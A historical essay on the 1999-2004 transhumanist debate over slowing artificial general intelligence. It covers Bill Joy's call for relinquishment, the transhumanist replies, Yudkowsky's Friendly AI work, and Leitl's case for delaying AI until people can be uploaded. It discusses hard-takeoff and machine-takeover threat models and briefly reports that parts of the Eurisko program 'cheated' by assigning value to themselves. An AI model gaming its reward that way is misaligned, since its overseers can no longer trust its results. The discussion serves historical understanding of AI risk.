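# The early-2000s debate over whether to slow the development of artificial general intelligence

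## The mailing lists, the institutes and the AI they expected

Between about 1999 and 2004, a small circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, argued over whether anyone should slow the development of artificial intelligence that equals or exceeds the human mind. They argued mostly by e-mail and in self-published papers. Most of them opposed a slowdown. Those who favored one feared that AI might end humanity. Those who wanted AI soon replied that people would go on dying during a delay and that other dangerous technologies might arrive first.

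The machine they had in mind is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. That phrase was only just coming into use. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* for a book that its editors then planned to call *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Other people wrote "strong AI", "seed AI", "transhuman AI", "superintelligence" or simply "AI". Some of these terms refer to a machine at human level and some to a machine far above it, but writers switched freely between them because many expected the step from one to the other to be short.

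### The lists and the institutes

The oldest of the forums was the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. It belonged to the circle around Max More, a philosopher who had helped to start the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and then founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell. They used "extropy", as the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and the capacity to improve. According to the sociologist James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the list and its offshoots drew thousands of subscribers, most of whom never met another extropian in person. The group's politics were largely libertarian.

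The Extropians list sometimes attracted serious people. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and several list regulars, to comment on the idea of a coming "Singularity" (explained below). Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* recounts that thirteen did so, and that the discussion then moved to the list for two weeks that September.

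One of those regulars was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenage writer and programmer who became the central figure of the debate. In April 1999, in *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate, restricted list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". He passed on three complaints about the Extropians list: it had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The new list's charter also ruled out some subjects, including "whether a future is desirable in principle", so anyone who wanted to argue that the whole project was a mistake had to do so on the Extropians list.

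The World Transhumanist Association had a more academic purpose. Its founders were David Pearce and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later taught at Oxford and wrote the most careful papers in the debate. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (Bostrom, autumn 1997), Bostrom counted only four transhumanist groups: one in Sweden, one in the Netherlands, one in Boston and the Extropy Institute. In *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association* (Bostrom, February 1998), he wrote that the new association aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline".

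Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) outlined a non-profit that would pay for a prototype AI and later for the final development project, starting with one or two full-time developers. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was founded in July 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was tiny in its early years, and sent out its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), only in May of that year.

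Much of the argument about the institute's plans took place on SL4, a list that was running by March 2000. The name stands for "shock level four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with advanced subjects taking precedence over the basics. Its readers included people in business as well as enthusiasts. In a reply on SL4, Greg A (2000), who signed as the chief executive of a software company, proposed extending human control through automation while restraining its growth enough to keep "our essential humanity".

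Four other people appear often below. Eugen Leitl, who posted from a Munich university address, was one of the few regulars who argued for holding AI back. Anders Sandberg was a Swedish neuroscientist active in the transhumanist groups from early on. Ben Goertzel was chief technology officer of Webmind, a company trying to build a general AI, and one of the two editors of the *Real AI* book. Bill Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who came to the subject from outside the institute and often disagreed with it. His essays and talks on AI are collected at *The Reductionist Apocalypse*.

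### The Singularity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into discussions of the future. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He chose the word because he had found, as a novelist, that a writer can extrapolate faster computers or longer lives but cannot work out what minds cleverer than the writer's own would do.

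By 1999 the word "singularity" had picked up other meanings, which Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, tried to distinguish. Some people used it for a date, most famously 2035, which they found by projecting when growing computing power would match an estimate of the brain's processing power. Others meant a curve that runs to infinity. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and that AIs running on those computers then take the research over. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. Those intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so on paper the speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Yudkowsky called this speculation half-serious. It assumes that only the speed of thought limits research, with no factories to build or experiments to wait for. Yudkowsky defended Vinge's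 meaning, which was also the one most of the debate relied on. Vinge used the word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the failure of prediction that follows from it.

### Seed AI and takeoff

A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design. It starts out less capable than a person, makes itself somewhat better, uses that improvement to find the next one, and continues until it is far beyond human ability. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier called this process an "intelligence explosion".

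The closest thing to a working example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that developed its own rules of thumb. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky credited it with promising results in game-playing and chip design. Its self-improvement could also go wrong. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, recalled that parts of Eurisko had learned to "cheat" by assigning value to themselves without doing anything useful. But a program from the early 1980s is thin evidence that a seed AI could work or that its goals could slip.

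In a soft takeoff the AI improves over years, while in a hard takeoff the improvement is over almost at once. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) added that people might even disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended. *Creating Friendly AI* contrasts "months or years" to reach a mind somewhat above the human level with "weeks or hours" to reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff more likely, but argued that designers should plan for one even if they doubted it. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, in heavy lorries. Likewise, a cautious forecaster may assume that AI improves slowly, but someone building one should assume that there will be no second try after the first version that passes the human level.

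The list members openly disagreed about how fast the rise to superhuman AI would be. When a newcomer asked in August 1999 what "surviving" the Singularity meant, Leitl replied that getting there would mean crossing "a sea of turmoil". In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky called that untrue and said that, given a worldwide network, some seed AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, it would all be finished "before anyone has time to panic". The essay *Singularity Analysis* was partly an answer to More, who doubted that AI would jump immediately from human-level to superhuman. None of them had experimental evidence. The speed mattered to the question of a slowdown because a government or a laboratory can watch a rise that takes years and call a halt, but if the rise takes hours, any holding back has to be done before the machine exists.

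### Nanotechnology and uploading

Molecular nanotechnology meant machines that build things atom by atom. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). The feared outcome was "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit and consume everything living. No such machine has been built.

Nanotechnology also mattered directly to AI because it promised enormous computing power. *Creating Friendly AI* gave figures for one of Drexler's designs, a mechanical computer made of rods a few thousand atoms in size. Each processor would carry out about 10⁹ instructions a second, and a cubic centimetre would hold about 10¹² processors, for a total of 10²¹ instructions a second. For the brain, Yudkowsky took 10¹⁴ synapses working at about 200 cycles a second and rounded the product up to 10¹⁷ operations a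 second. A cubic centimetre of these processors would therefore have ten thousand times the raw capacity of a brain. This calculation covers only the hardware, and people might still not know what program to run on it. Still, it led people on the lists to expect that whichever technology came first would bring the other soon after.

Uploading means scanning a human brain and running it as software. In the standard version, which follows the roboticist Hans Moravec, microscopic robots replace the brain's neurons one at a time. Each robot observes a neuron until it can predict all of the neuron's output, then replaces the cell and takes over its work. The person moves from flesh to machine without losing consciousness. This version of uploading needs advanced nanotechnology, so holding AI back until it is ready would also mean waiting for that technology.

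### Existential risk and Friendly AI

In 2002 Bostrom supplied the standard term for the worst outcomes, "existential risk", meaning a risk that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Yudkowsky had already used a narrower concept in *The Plan to Singularity*, where failure meant any event that sterilised the Earth and so prevented the Singularity for good. Bostrom's definition also covers futures in which people survive but never come close to their potential, so a permanent ban on advanced technology could itself count as an existential catastrophe.

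The Singularity Institute used "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose goals reliably benefit people. The capital letter marks a technical term, which describes how the system behaves, not whether it has friendly feelings. Yudkowsky required the AI to stay Friendly however intelligent it became, which ruled out any safeguard that worked only because the AI was limited or had been deceived.

### How near they thought it was

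In a 1999 posting, again under the heading *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the year other researchers would get there without him and said he would like to have it done by 2005. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010, with 2005 preferable, but described this as a deadline for beating more destructive technologies and "not the most likely date".

By October 2000 the caution had gone, and the introduction to the Singularity on the institute's website gave a "best guess" that its final-stage AI would pass the human level sometime between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". This was roughly the date that had been a deadline a few months earlier. Yudkowsky gave a reason for the optimism in a note he added to the *Plan*. A better understanding of seed AI, he explained, might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. The institute also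 warned that the figure was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. But it had no working system to extrapolate from, and the deadline may well have influenced the estimate.

Some on the Extropians list said as much at the time. That same month Leitl (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, quoted with approval another member, Andrew Lias, who said that the strong AI community had "repeatedly embarrassed itself" with over-confident estimates. In another message in the thread, also titled *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, a member was frightened by the prospect and would probably have lobbied for a safe delay if there had seemed to be any way to get one.

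The forecast failed. The institute never finished a seed AI, and by the end of 2020 no one had built the kind of machine it had described. The institute was also wrong about the method. On the same web page, it had rejected the idea that enough data or computing power alone would produce general intelligence, and had proposed designing the mind part by part. The large advances came instead from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. *Futurist Thought and Singularity* (2010), in a remark from May 2020, dates that shift to a paper from December 2012.

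By the spring of 2004, the institute itself had become vaguer about the date. Its description of the Singularity, quoted in *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004), now placed the event in "the next few years or decades". Vinge had given a wider range from the start. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) kept to that range.

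### The main texts, 1999 to 2004

- Early 1999: Yudkowsky's postings to the Extropians list on the race between AI and nanotechnology.
- 1999 to 2000: Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity*.
- April 2000 (online in March): Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired*, a call by the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems to give up research into the most dangerous technologies.
- October 2000: the Singularity Institute's online introduction to the Singularity, with the forecast of 2005 to 2020.
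- 15 June 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, after a draft that had circulated since April. One chapter deals with policy, including regulation and relinquishment (Joy's word for giving the research up).
- 2002: Bostrom, "Existential Risks", in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.
- 2002: Hibbard, *Super-Intelligent Machines*.
- 2003: Bostrom, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence".
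- 2003: Bostrom, "Astronomical Waste", in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*.
- May 2004: Yudkowsky, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", on what goals a Friendly AI should have.

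## Bill Joy's call to give up research, and the transhumanist replies

In its first year, the debate about slowing AI stayed mostly on the mailing lists. Bill Joy brought it to a wide audience in April 2000. He had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as ignorant about computers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated as "GNR", might each end humanity, and that people should give up the most dangerous work in these fields.

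Joy's alarm came from the ideas of people whom the transhumanists admired. In the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar after a conference, he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and then Hans Moravec's *Robot*. He took their forecasts seriously but thought the future they described would probably turn out badly.

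### Joy's argument

Joy began from a forecast about hardware. Until 1999 he had expected computer chips to stop improving around 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical, and Joy concluded that the improvement could continue for another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That assumes about twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months.

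Joy thought the danger came mainly from copying. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, a nanoscale machine or a robot might make more of itself and spread. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that messages and programs could multiply out of control. At worst they disabled a machine or a network, but runaway copies in the physical world might destroy living things.

He also thought far more people could do the damage. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programs. The new technologies would require mostly knowledge, which anyone can copy. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that a small group, or one person, could bring it about. Companies were doing most of the research for profit, and he saw nothing in the market that would slow them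 down.

Joy considered two ways out and rejected both. If people fled into space, most of humanity would stay behind, and the dangers would probably follow those who left. The other way was to build defenses, such as Drexler's proposed shield of nanomachines that would work as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He added briefly that shields against genetic engineering and robotics would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

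This is the weakest step in the essay. Nanotechnology is the only case for which Joy described how a shield could go wrong. A vaccine does not obviously threaten people the way a germ does. A shield against AI might be dangerous because a system able to stop a superintelligent machine might have to be superintelligent too, but Joy did not make that argument.

Having ruled out those alternatives, Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice. He wanted people to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. To show the urgency, he cited two estimates. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil had given humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both were personal judgments about humanity's prospects in general, and neither man estimated how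 much of the risk came from AI or how much of it relinquishment would remove.

### What Joy meant by robotics

In the essay, "robotics" includes AI. Joy used the term for intelligent machines that would do people's work and for the uploading of human minds, which he called downloading. He thought computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and wrote that it would then be only a small step to a robot species, meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. He had allowed more time in a talk six months earlier, in October 1999. In the text of that talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) wrote that people might create "artificial intelligences that exceed our own" within the next century.

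Joy borrowed most of his account of what intelligent machines would do to people. One part came from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and whose manifesto Kurzweil had quoted. In Kaczynski's scenario, people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better. Eventually society is too complicated for anyone to run without the machines, and turning them off would be suicide, even though they never seized power. In his alternative scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs the rest of humanity.

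Joy also drew on Moravec, who expected robots to outcompete humans. When the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He thought taxes and laws might delay this for a long time. Joy himself also doubted that a person uploaded into a machine would still be human in any sense we understand.

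Joy's premise about small groups strongly supports his case on engineered germs but adds little to his case on AI, since none of these stories involves a lone fanatic with a recipe. Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians list, noticed the problem early. He complained about the "GNR" label in *Re: Event on April 1* and explained why in June, in *Re: Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000). Finney expected nanotechnology to be dangerous mainly through misuse, and biotechnology through accidents and weapons. He thought the likely problem with AI was the difficulty of living in a world where humans may not be the most intelligent beings, rather than copying or misuse.

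Finney was right about the danger, and his point also affects the remedy. Keeping dangerous knowledge from terrorists would not stop a respectable, well-meaning company from building a machine it cannot control.

### Inspections and an oath

Joy looked to the history of weapons for guidance. The physicists at Los Alamos kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered, even though Germany had been their original reason for building it. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic weapons under international control, failed. But the United States later gave up biological weapons on its own, without conditions, because it realized that others could easily copy them once someone had developed them. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Joy called this a "shining example" of relinquishment.

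Joy admitted that checking compliance would be hard, because the new technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses, and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. He wanted something like the arrangements for biological weapons, on a far larger scale, with inspectors covering online activity as well as laboratories. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before they would admit inspectors, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was a poor model, though, because it has no inspection system.

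Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, under which they would refuse to work on means of mass destruction and would report violations even at great personal risk. He wrote that he would have a moral duty to stop his own work on reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous.

Joy wrote of relinquishing "certain" GNR (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) technologies but never listed them. He was not against all genetic engineering, since he thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. An inspector checking whether people had given up AI would need to know whether to look for a very fast computer, a program above some level of ability or a robot that can build robots. Joy did not choose among these, so his critics could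 attack whichever version of relinquishment they found least plausible.

### The debate at Stanford

On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec together at Stanford University to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The panel also included Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the astronomer Frank Drake, and John Holland and John Koza, pioneers of programs that evolve their own solutions. One attendee estimated the crowd at 700 to 800 in a report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000).

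In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, Mike Linksvayer (2000) told the Extropians list that he had heard two separate debates. In one, the speakers argued mostly about how soon intelligent machines would come, because Hofstadter had invited nobody who thought that intelligence requires a biological brain. Kurzweil and Moravec relied on the growth of computing power. Holland compared AI to fusion power, which had absorbed billions of dollars over five decades without success because, in his view, the theory was not good enough.

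Koza estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, based on about 10¹² connections each working in about a millisecond, according to Craig Kaplan's notes, which the Ceptual Institute posted in *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000). That is a hundredth of Yudkowsky's figure in *Creating Friendly AI*. Koza's evolved programs had begun to match people on small tasks only after as many operations as the brain would perform in one to three seconds, which took an ordinary computer months. Linksvayer was not sure that this made AI as hard as Koza suggested, because once a program has learned something, anyone can copy it without repeating the learning.

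In the other debate Joy defended relinquishment, with some support from Koza, against Merkle, Moravec and Kurzweil. He talked mostly about plagues, arguing that the world has millions of disturbed people and that only a few of them would need to engineer a germ. Linksvayer recalled him putting the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent, a range that matches the Leslie and Kurzweil estimates in his essay. Joy also suggested strict corporate liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. A footnote to his own essay contains the obvious objection that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere.

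Moravec agreed with Joy that the new technologies need no special materials and can be developed on a small scale, and said this made the chance of stopping them "essentially zero". In his talk, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he compared them to dynamite. He said that anyone can learn to make explosives, and that society has developed ways to cope with the people who do. If somebody released an engineered disease, he argued, a thousand times as many people would work on countermeasures as had made it, though he conceded that it might do considerable damage first.

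This is a serious answer on germs, but Moravec gave no similar answer on AI and did not discuss what people would do if reasoning robots turned against them. He treated robotics as a way to escape disease, since a person who has become a machine cannot get sick. The rest of his talk was a product plan. He hoped for a robot vacuum cleaner before 2010, with a computer about as capable as a guppy's brain. Later robots would match a lizard and then a mouse, and after thirty or forty years they would reason.

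Merkle gave three reasons against relinquishment: people need research to understand what they are talking about, bad actors will get the technology anyway, and technology saves lives. When Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, he avoided the question, according to the Ceptual Institute report. Linksvayer thought Merkle was right but complained that he had not tried to address Joy's points. Holland came closest to a middle position, wanting official bodies to regulate and discuss the dangers, mainly to avoid irreversible mistakes. Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software. Half an hour later he conceded that some caution was probably wise.

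### Max More's three charges

The Extropians were harsher on Joy than the general public was. In *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, More quoted one member's first reaction, that the essay was "pretty standard Luddite stuff". In July *Wired* printed responses from 85 readers, and in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) another member was disappointed that most were favorable.

The Extropy Institute published More's own reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, in May 2000. In it, he called Joy uninformed and described relinquishment as "unworkable" and "ethically appalling".

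More was careless in making the first charge. He wrote that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had alarmed Joy, but Kurzweil had been talking with Searle. He complained that Joy gave no credit to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, but Joy had described the institute's purpose. He also complained that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's scenario of people gradually merging with machines, but Joy had discussed it and rejected it. More had a better case on AI, because Joy cited none of the transhumanists' work on a self-improving AI that turns out to be unfriendly. More insisted that such work existed, but he did not name any of it either.

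More argued that relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He added that a partial ban would favor the worst actors. More treated universal agreement as Joy's assumption, but Joy came closer to wishing for it, and admitted that humanity lacked the collective wisdom to make it practical. More also ignored Joy's best example, the American decision to give up biological weapons. That decision shows that relinquishment can begin before everyone agrees, though it doesn't prove that the world would give up AI.

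More's ethical charge began with Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may win an eternity in heaven. According to More, Joy was making the same kind of bet. If relinquishment greatly reduced the risk of extinction and required little sacrifice, it would be the right choice. More denied both conditions. He put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero, and he argued that relinquishment would mean untreated disease and deaths from aging. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Joy, because Pascal's bet works even if the chance of winning is tiny, whereas Joy cited risks of 30 percent or more. More's examples of what would be lost were also mostly medical, such as implants that restore hearing and cures from genetics and nanotechnology. Developers could pursue many of these without building a machine more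 intelligent than a person.

More also argued that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress, because mere survival is not enough. Joy could not have answered this with better evidence about AI or treaties because, as More recognized, the two men wanted different things. More later turned his outlook into a general rule, the Proactionary Principle.

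### Kurzweil's narrower limits

Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to the danger and continued to defend him against people who thought it was far-fetched. In *Promise and Peril*, an article from October, Kurzweil (2000) argued that forecasters go wrong by assuming that change will continue at today's pace. He estimated that the pace was doubling about every ten years, so the 21st century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the current rate. That total is right if each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end (20 + 40 + 80 and so on, up to 10,240, makes 20,460 years). If each decade is counted at its starting pace, the total is half that. "Progress" also has no agreed unit, and nobody can use the figure to work out when a machine will think.

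Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He argued that harmful and useful technologies grow out of the same research. With some embarrassment, he quoted Kaczynski's argument that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, so society cannot keep the "good" parts of technology and throw away the "bad" ones. Kurzweil also called nanotechnology inevitable, because many separate projects were making things smaller for different reasons and nobody could cancel them all. Michael Lyons, a corporate lawyer whose letter appeared in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), objected to talking about computers this way. He pointed out that if everyone died tomorrow, biological evolution would continue but the "evolution" of computers would stop, so people still controlled how computers developed.

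Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline under which researchers would not build physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which nanomachines cannot copy themselves without instructions from a secure central computer. Linksvayer, who had heard about this design at Stanford, objected that somebody could send harmful instructions to a nanomachine if its software had security flaws. Kurzweil also wanted regulation, technical defenses and computer-assisted police surveillance.

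Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defenses can work. He estimated that the harm from viruses was less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks. Joy had already said he found this history unhelpful because a computer virus cannot kill anyone. Kurzweil answered that people would respond much more strongly to a deadly threat. They probably would, but that would help only if the first attack left them time to respond.

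Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than the word "relinquishment" suggested. Kurzweil defined it as abandoning certain fields entirely, but Joy had accepted golden rice and agreed that dangerous and legitimate work are hard to separate. In his letter to *Wired*, quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil said they disagreed only about "the granularity of relinquishment". He added that narrow limits would give people more time to develop defenses. Vernor Vinge liked Kurzweil's phrase, and in his own letter warned against any relinquishment whose enforcers would have to keep the forbidden technology. Kurzweil could fairly ask Joy where to draw the line, since Joy's essay did not specify one.

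### Dertouzos on foresight

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, was not a transhumanist. In *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a column for *MIT Technology Review*, he argued that no one can judge a technology in advance. Engineers had built time-shared computers in 1963 to divide the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. The American defense research agency had built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying more computers for its contractors. Both turned out to matter because they let people share information. He argued that hindsight does not settle such questions either, since people still disagree about whether cars have been good for society.

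Joy needed less foresight than this, however. He could see that a technology might kill everyone without weighing all its good and bad effects. Kurzweil made the same point in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, their exchange in the magazine in January 2001, where he called the unpredictability of technology "irrelevant". If every college can make a self-replicating germ, people can see the danger without foreseeing every use of a biology laboratory. And if technology is too unpredictable for people to foresee harm, they also cannot predict that it will be safe.

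Dertouzos replied that a technology is like an axe, which can be used to build a house or kill an enemy. He argued that the proportion of good to evil uses depends on the proportion of good to evil people, which stays roughly constant. This does not address Joy's fear that each evil person would soon be able to do much more damage. If a single murderer could start a plague, the danger would grow even if the share of murderers stayed the same.

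In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) accepted that self-replicating technologies were a real problem but thought that Joy's predictions had left out the ways society shapes and restrains new inventions.

### Which replies bear on AI

The most direct reply to Joy on AI was that it was not coming soon. Dertouzos wrote that machines do not get smarter by getting faster, any more than people do by moving their arms faster. He saw nothing on the research horizon that would make computers intelligent. Davies pointed out in a letter to *Wired* (*Letters to the Editor*) that much advanced AI research did not strain existing computers, and concluded that the bottleneck was understanding. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, Raj Reddy, founder of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, did not believe that society would invest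 billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities.

These critics were right that Joy went from fast computers in 2030 to intelligent robots in 2030 with almost no argument in between. But Reddy was wrong about the money, since companies later invested far more than that in AI. Hardware also mattered more than Davies and Dertouzos thought, because deep learning improved largely by using more computing power and data.

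Dertouzos advised waiting for evidence and being ready to stop when danger was imminent, which is sensible only if the takeoff is soft.

More wanted people to "embrace and extend" AI if it arrived, absorbing each advance into their bodies and organizations so that no separate race of machines would ever confront them. This plan fits his doubts about a hard takeoff, but it requires people to improve about as fast as machines, and moving a program to a faster computer is much easier than upgrading a brain. It also does not help people who, like Joy, do not want to merge with machines. More also called for preventive measures against "rogue AIs" but did not describe any.

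Some Extropians questioned whether it would be a loss if machines replaced humans. In *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us*, posted in March 2000, a member distinguished the end of humanity in its present form from the end of every intelligence that resembles it. All Extropians would oppose grey goo or a plague that killed everyone, but Moravec would accept a world without humans if robots had taken over as our "Mind Children". This answers Joy on AI only for someone who shares Moravec's values and expects the machines to be worthy heirs. A superintelligence that killed everyone in pursuit of some trivial goal would be little better than grey goo.

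Kurzweil conceded more to Joy than the others did, but he had the least to offer on keeping AI friendly. He asked who could be sure that robots more intelligent than people would remain "reliably friendly", but did not pursue the question. His specific limits all concern physical devices and organisms that copy themselves, so they would not restrict a seed AI running on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky made the question of friendliness his main work. In February 2001 he told the Extropians list that the dangers Joy described were all "more or less real" and that only Joy's remedies were unworkable.

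## The case for holding AI back until people could be uploaded

Most of the transhumanists who answered Joy rejected any attempt to hold back AI. Eugen Leitl, who posted regularly to the Extropians list from Munich, agreed with Joy about the danger but did not want a permanent ban. He did not object to minds far beyond the human level, but he did object to such a mind improving itself while "we're trapped outside", as he put it in 2002. He therefore wanted to delay self-improving AI until people could move into computers themselves. He argued for this there between 2000 and 2002, mostly against Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute.

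An earlier proposal to upload people first came in July 1999, when a member who posted as "den Otter" called it suicidal to build a superintelligence and hope it would be benevolent. He proposed that a group develop uploading and then upload all its members at once. Yudkowsky replied that he expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI in 2020, the first uploads in 2040 and uploading for the average person in 2060. On that timeline, the group would have to prevent a nanotechnology war for 45 years, keep him from writing an AI for 40, and stop dictators from uploading themselves for 20. His dates were guesses, but if AI would otherwise arrive before uploading, anyone who wants uploading first does have to delay AI until uploading is possible.

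Leitl also expected AI to come first, writing in September 1999 that it "might be here much sooner than uploads" and would be very dangerous to build. When he added that rushing AI was at least as bad as rushing nanotechnology, Yudkowsky asked what he proposed instead.

### September 2000: speeding up and holding back

A year later, on 28 September 2000, Leitl replied to another member who had asked how to make sure that AIs stay friendly. He said he knew of no way, and that the only thing that might work was to build no AI by evolutionary methods "until we have mature uploads". He wrote that relinquishment would not last, but that "speeding up some things while inhibiting another" might save people. Bostrom later called this general approach differential technological development.

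Leitl thought that nobody would ever write an important AI by hand. He expected one to come from an evolutionary method, which makes many random variations of a program, keeps the ones that do best on some test, and varies those again. Evolution has no intelligence, yet it produced people, and he thought a much faster version of it would work on computers.

This was also why he expected AI to be hostile. Leitl argued that the first AI on the network would fill it with slightly altered copies of itself. Because copying a program is much faster than adding computers, the copies would immediately have to compete for room, and he saw no lasting escape from this competition. Yudkowsky objected that an AI would spread this way only if it had a drive to reproduce at the expense of its own welfare. Atkins added that the institute had no plans to use evolutionary programming, so Leitl should worry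 about that least of all. Leitl's argument is a good reason to fear AIs that evolve by competing with one another, but it doesn't show that AIs built in other ways would be hostile. He later wanted to stop those too.

In early October Atkins pressed Leitl for a policy. Leitl said he had no "silver bullet". He wanted no regulation while AI remained far below the human level, because the field was already ailing. Once AI came close to that level, he wanted to reduce the number of dangerous experiments during a risky period, though he did not hope to stop them all. He admitted that enforcement would be oppressive and even violent, and that beyond an early point it would do more damage than good and provoke rebellion. He hoped that researchers would regulate themselves, as the Foresight Institute had tried to arrange for nanotechnology. He also thought that a computer with too little memory and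 speed could not exceed a human, even with perfect software. But he considered the internet as a whole already large enough, so people would have to secure it against self-spreading programs.

Leitl told Atkins that he had followed the logic of the debate to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold". He did not plan to campaign for it, because he was no good at politics and did not expect the threat to matter for another two or three decades.

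### April and May 2001: "hold the horses"

The following April, Leitl wrote more bluntly that Joy was "right on the money" and that people should "just hold the horses until we're ready". He thought that even without certainty, a more than negligible chance of catastrophe made the attempt a terrible idea.

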